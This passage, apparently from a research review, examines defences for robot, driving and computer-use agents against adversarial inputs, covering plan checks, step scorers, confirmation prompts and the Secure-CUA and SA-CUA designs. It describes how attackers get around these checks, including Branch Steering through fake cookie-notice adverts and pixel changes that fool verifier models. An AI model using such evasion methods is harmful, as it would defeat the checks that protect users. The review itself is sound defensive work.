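Out of 10,000 runs, 100 would be attacks, and the check would catch about 93 of them. It would also stop about 1,290 of the 9,900 normal runs. Someone investigating each alarm would find nothing wrong 93% of the time and might soon stop looking. For half of the alarms to be real, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 13% to about 0.9%. Even with GPT-5's better figures for subtasks, only about 18% of alarms would be real.

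Repeated planning could make false alarms more of a problem. If the 13% applies to each plan and the errors are independent, a normal run with ten plans has a 75% chance of at least one false alarm. But the software would also have several chances to detect an attack that needs several false plans in a row. Waiting for two or three alarms before stopping the robot might therefore work better than either figure suggests.

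A plan can also match the instruction and still be wrong. If a patch makes InstructVLA mistake the knife for the carrot, its subtask is still to pick up the carrot. The text encoder compares only the words, so it does not flag the error, and the arm reaches for the knife. The version for boxes uses a detector that examines the scene separately, so it catches this error unless the patch also fools the detector.

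For a car, the instruction may be no help in checking the steps. A passenger who asks to go to the station hasn't said whether the next light is red. Both "stop at the line" and "carry on" are consistent with the request, so a false chain of the kind CAD tries to plant would pass the check. So would the steps of a web agent that sets out to buy the cheapest motorcycle and relies on a false caption about the price.

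Huang and colleagues report no test against an attacker who knew of the check. Such an attacker could try to fool the object detector with the same patch, or leave the plan alone and attack only the movement. Attacking only the movement seldom worked on any of the three robot models. The check may therefore be more useful than its detection rate implies, because an attacker who evades it by leaving the plan correct gives up the part of the attack that worked best. A stronger attack on movement alone would remove this advantage.

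### Scoring each step of the reasoning

A process reward model judges each step of another model's reasoning, not just the final answer. It could catch a false step even when the instruction contains nothing about that step. In *What, Whether and How?*, Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026) tested how well existing multimodal models judge steps in reasoning chains that include cropping and zooming.

The benchmark has 1,206 chains with 12,714 steps. Human annotators marked 53% of the steps as correct, 41% as incorrect and 6% as neutral. The models made these errors without any attack on the images, so the results show how well a scorer finds ordinary mistakes.

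GPT-4o classified 31% of steps correctly, Gemini 2.5 Flash 37% and the open model Ovis2-34B 42%, while humans classified more than 80% correctly. LLaVA-OneVision-7B had the highest model accuracy, at 52%, but almost never identified an error. It probably labelled nearly every step as correct, which would score about 53% on this benchmark.

Most of the models were too lenient. In a separate comparison, Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly judged 79% of correct samples but only 39% of incorrect ones. These figures can't average to its overall 37%, so the two tests must have counted differently. If used to flag errors, it would catch 39% of them and wrongly flag 21% of correct samples, which is only a little better than flagging samples at random. InertiaGuard, the detector for planted triggers, was far more reliable at its own task, even against attackers who knew how it worked.

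As a scorer, GPT-4o caught 79% of cases in which the answer didn't follow from the reasoning, but under 5% of cases in which the model being scored had used its cropping or zooming tools wrongly. Most of the larger models showed the same pattern, though the gap was often smaller. A scorer like this would therefore be more likely to notice an attack that changed only the answer than one that made the model look at the wrong region.

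Scoring can still improve results. Zhou and colleagues had models propose eight versions of each step and used a scorer to pick the best. Accuracy rose by 1% to 8% for most of the models, while PixelReasoner gained little or nothing. The gain could disappear if the image has been altered, because the scorer receives the same altered pixels as the model. The scorers were models from 2025 or earlier, and newer ones may score steps more accurately.

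### Between the decision and the action

The last chance to stop a false step comes when the software turns the decision into a movement or a click. Lu Wang and colleagues tested an output filter that works at this point. On LMDrive, it limits extreme steering and other control commands, but it recovered only 15% of the score lost to CAD. The filter wouldn't stop a car from driving through a red light at an ordinary speed, because that isn't an extreme command. A filter strict enough to catch more attacks might also block a sharp turn needed to avoid a pedestrian.

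Asking the user to confirm consequential actions is a more flexible check. When Liao and colleagues tested OpenAI's Operator, this check cut the attacks' success rate to about a quarter of what it was when the user approved everything. That result assumes an attentive user who can recognise the attack. If a false caption has led the agent to identify the wrong motorcycle as the cheapest, its request for confirmation may repeat the false claim, and the user would have to open the listing to discover the error.

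Confirmation also doesn't help if the click lands on something other than what the user approved, so phone and desktop agents need to check the screen again just before they act.

### Fixing the whole plan before looking

The defences so far either make a false step less likely or try to catch one before it does harm. Another approach is to build the agent so that untrusted content can't give it new instructions. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (Foerster, Blanchard and colleagues, 2026) divides a computer-use agent into two models. A planner reads the user's request and writes a complete program before it receives any information from the screen. A perception model then looks at the screen and supplies the information the program needs, such as where a button is, but it can't change the program.

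The planner has to prepare for situations it can't observe. Its programs therefore observe the screen, verify a guess about it and only then act. To log in to a site, for example, a program might check whether the login page is open, with one branch for each answer. The programs averaged 213 lines of code and about 40 branches, compared with 52 lines and four branches for similar plans in a benchmark where agents call software tools directly. About half of each program was written for situations that didn't arise.

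The design guarantees control-flow integrity, which means the agent can take only actions that the planner wrote into the program, in an order that the program allows. A hidden instruction to email a password does nothing if no branch of the program sends an email. This holds even if the attacker knows exactly how the system works, because the defence doesn't depend on recognising the instruction.

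With the defence, agents on OSWorld, a benchmark of desktop tasks, kept at most 57% of the performance that frontier models had without it, though some small open models improved by up to 19%. The tests counted a task as solved if any of several attempts succeeded, which assumes that someone can tell which attempt worked.

The guarantee covers the program but not the answers it receives. Foerster and colleagues call the remaining attack Branch Steering. Many web tasks begin with a check for a cookie notice, so the program will probably contain a branch that finds the notice and clicks on it. An attacker can buy an advert that looks like a cookie notice. The perception model reports the advert's position, the program clicks there, and the agent arrives at the attacker's site even though the attacker gave it no instructions.

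Branch Steering targets an intermediate decision almost exclusively. The attacker can't choose the agent's actions and can influence them only by corrupting the agent's judgement of the screen. When the perception model gives a false report, the program always takes the corresponding branch, whereas an ordinary agent might detect that something was wrong.

Foerster and colleagues tried two checks on the perception model and designed attacks to get around each. The first check compares the model's answer with the page's code, but an attacker who controls the advert also controls its code and can route the click through harmless sites to hide where it leads. The second uses an independent model to confirm the answer. To get around it, the researchers altered the advert's pixels so that the perception model returned a plausible position and explanation. They conclude that any defence against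 false answers on a computer screen will work only some of the time, unlike the guarantee about the program.

### Fixing one action at a time

Choudhary, Christodorescu and colleagues (2026), in *Secure-CUA*, reduced this drawback by committing to one action at a time instead of a whole task. At each step, the software covers the untrusted parts of the screen with labelled placeholders. The model uses what remains visible to write a short program for its next action, including the questions to be answered about the covered parts and the permitted uses of the answers. An isolated model then answers the questions, and the software carries out the program.

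Suppose that a shop owner asks the agent to copy a customer's review into a product's description field. The model writes a program that types the text of the review into that field. If the review contains an instruction to change the title instead, the agent types the instruction into the description along with everything else. In simplified notation:

action = f(trusted screen, z), where z = g(untrusted screen)

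The program fixes both functions before anything reads the untrusted content. The function g determines what information comes out of that content, and f determines what that information can change. In the example, z can change the text that the agent types but not the field.

The agent must also click in the right place. It may correctly decide to use the description field but then click on the title because a misleading advert has made it misjudge where the field is. Secure-CUA therefore finds the target on the covered screen, where the advert isn't visible.

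Choudhary and colleagues ran 400 website tasks from the WebArena benchmark five times each with Claude Opus 5, GPT-5.6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash. The defended agent completed 53.6% of tasks, about 97% of the undefended agent's rate of 55.1%. An agent that fixed the whole plan in advance completed 13.2%, or 24% of the undefended rate. That design did much better on OSWorld, but the benchmarks and models differ.

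None of these runs included an attack. The evidence for security is a proof that covers attackers who know the system and adapt to it. It assumes that the software has labelled all attacker-controlled content as untrusted and that the attacker can't tamper with the software. The proof can't show how often those assumptions hold on real websites.

Even if they hold, the attacker can still supply false information. To find the cheapest motorcycle, the program has to get the price from each listing and pick the lowest. If an altered photo makes the isolated model report a false price, the program runs exactly as written and picks the attacker's motorcycle. The proof allows this influence because the task can't be done without information from the sellers. Secure-CUA therefore protects strongly against instructions hidden in a page, but much less against the false captions that Wu and colleagues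 studied.

*Towards Safe Autonomy for Computer Use* (2026) describes a similar agent, SA-CUA, in which the user lists trusted websites and email contacts. The planner sees only trusted content. It asks a separate model about the rest, and the model must answer in a form the planner specifies. The planner receives the answer as a value it can use but not read. It can also choose to uncover part of the screen, which makes the agent more flexible but could expose the planner to an attacker's text. The design assumes that nobody has broken into a trusted source.

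These designs need a boundary between trusted and untrusted content. A web page can provide one because its code distinguishes the shop's own buttons from customers' reviews. A robot's camera provides no such boundary, because the carrot, the knife and the patch on the table all appear in the same image. The robot also needs to see the table to plan its grasp, so a defence can't simply hide it.
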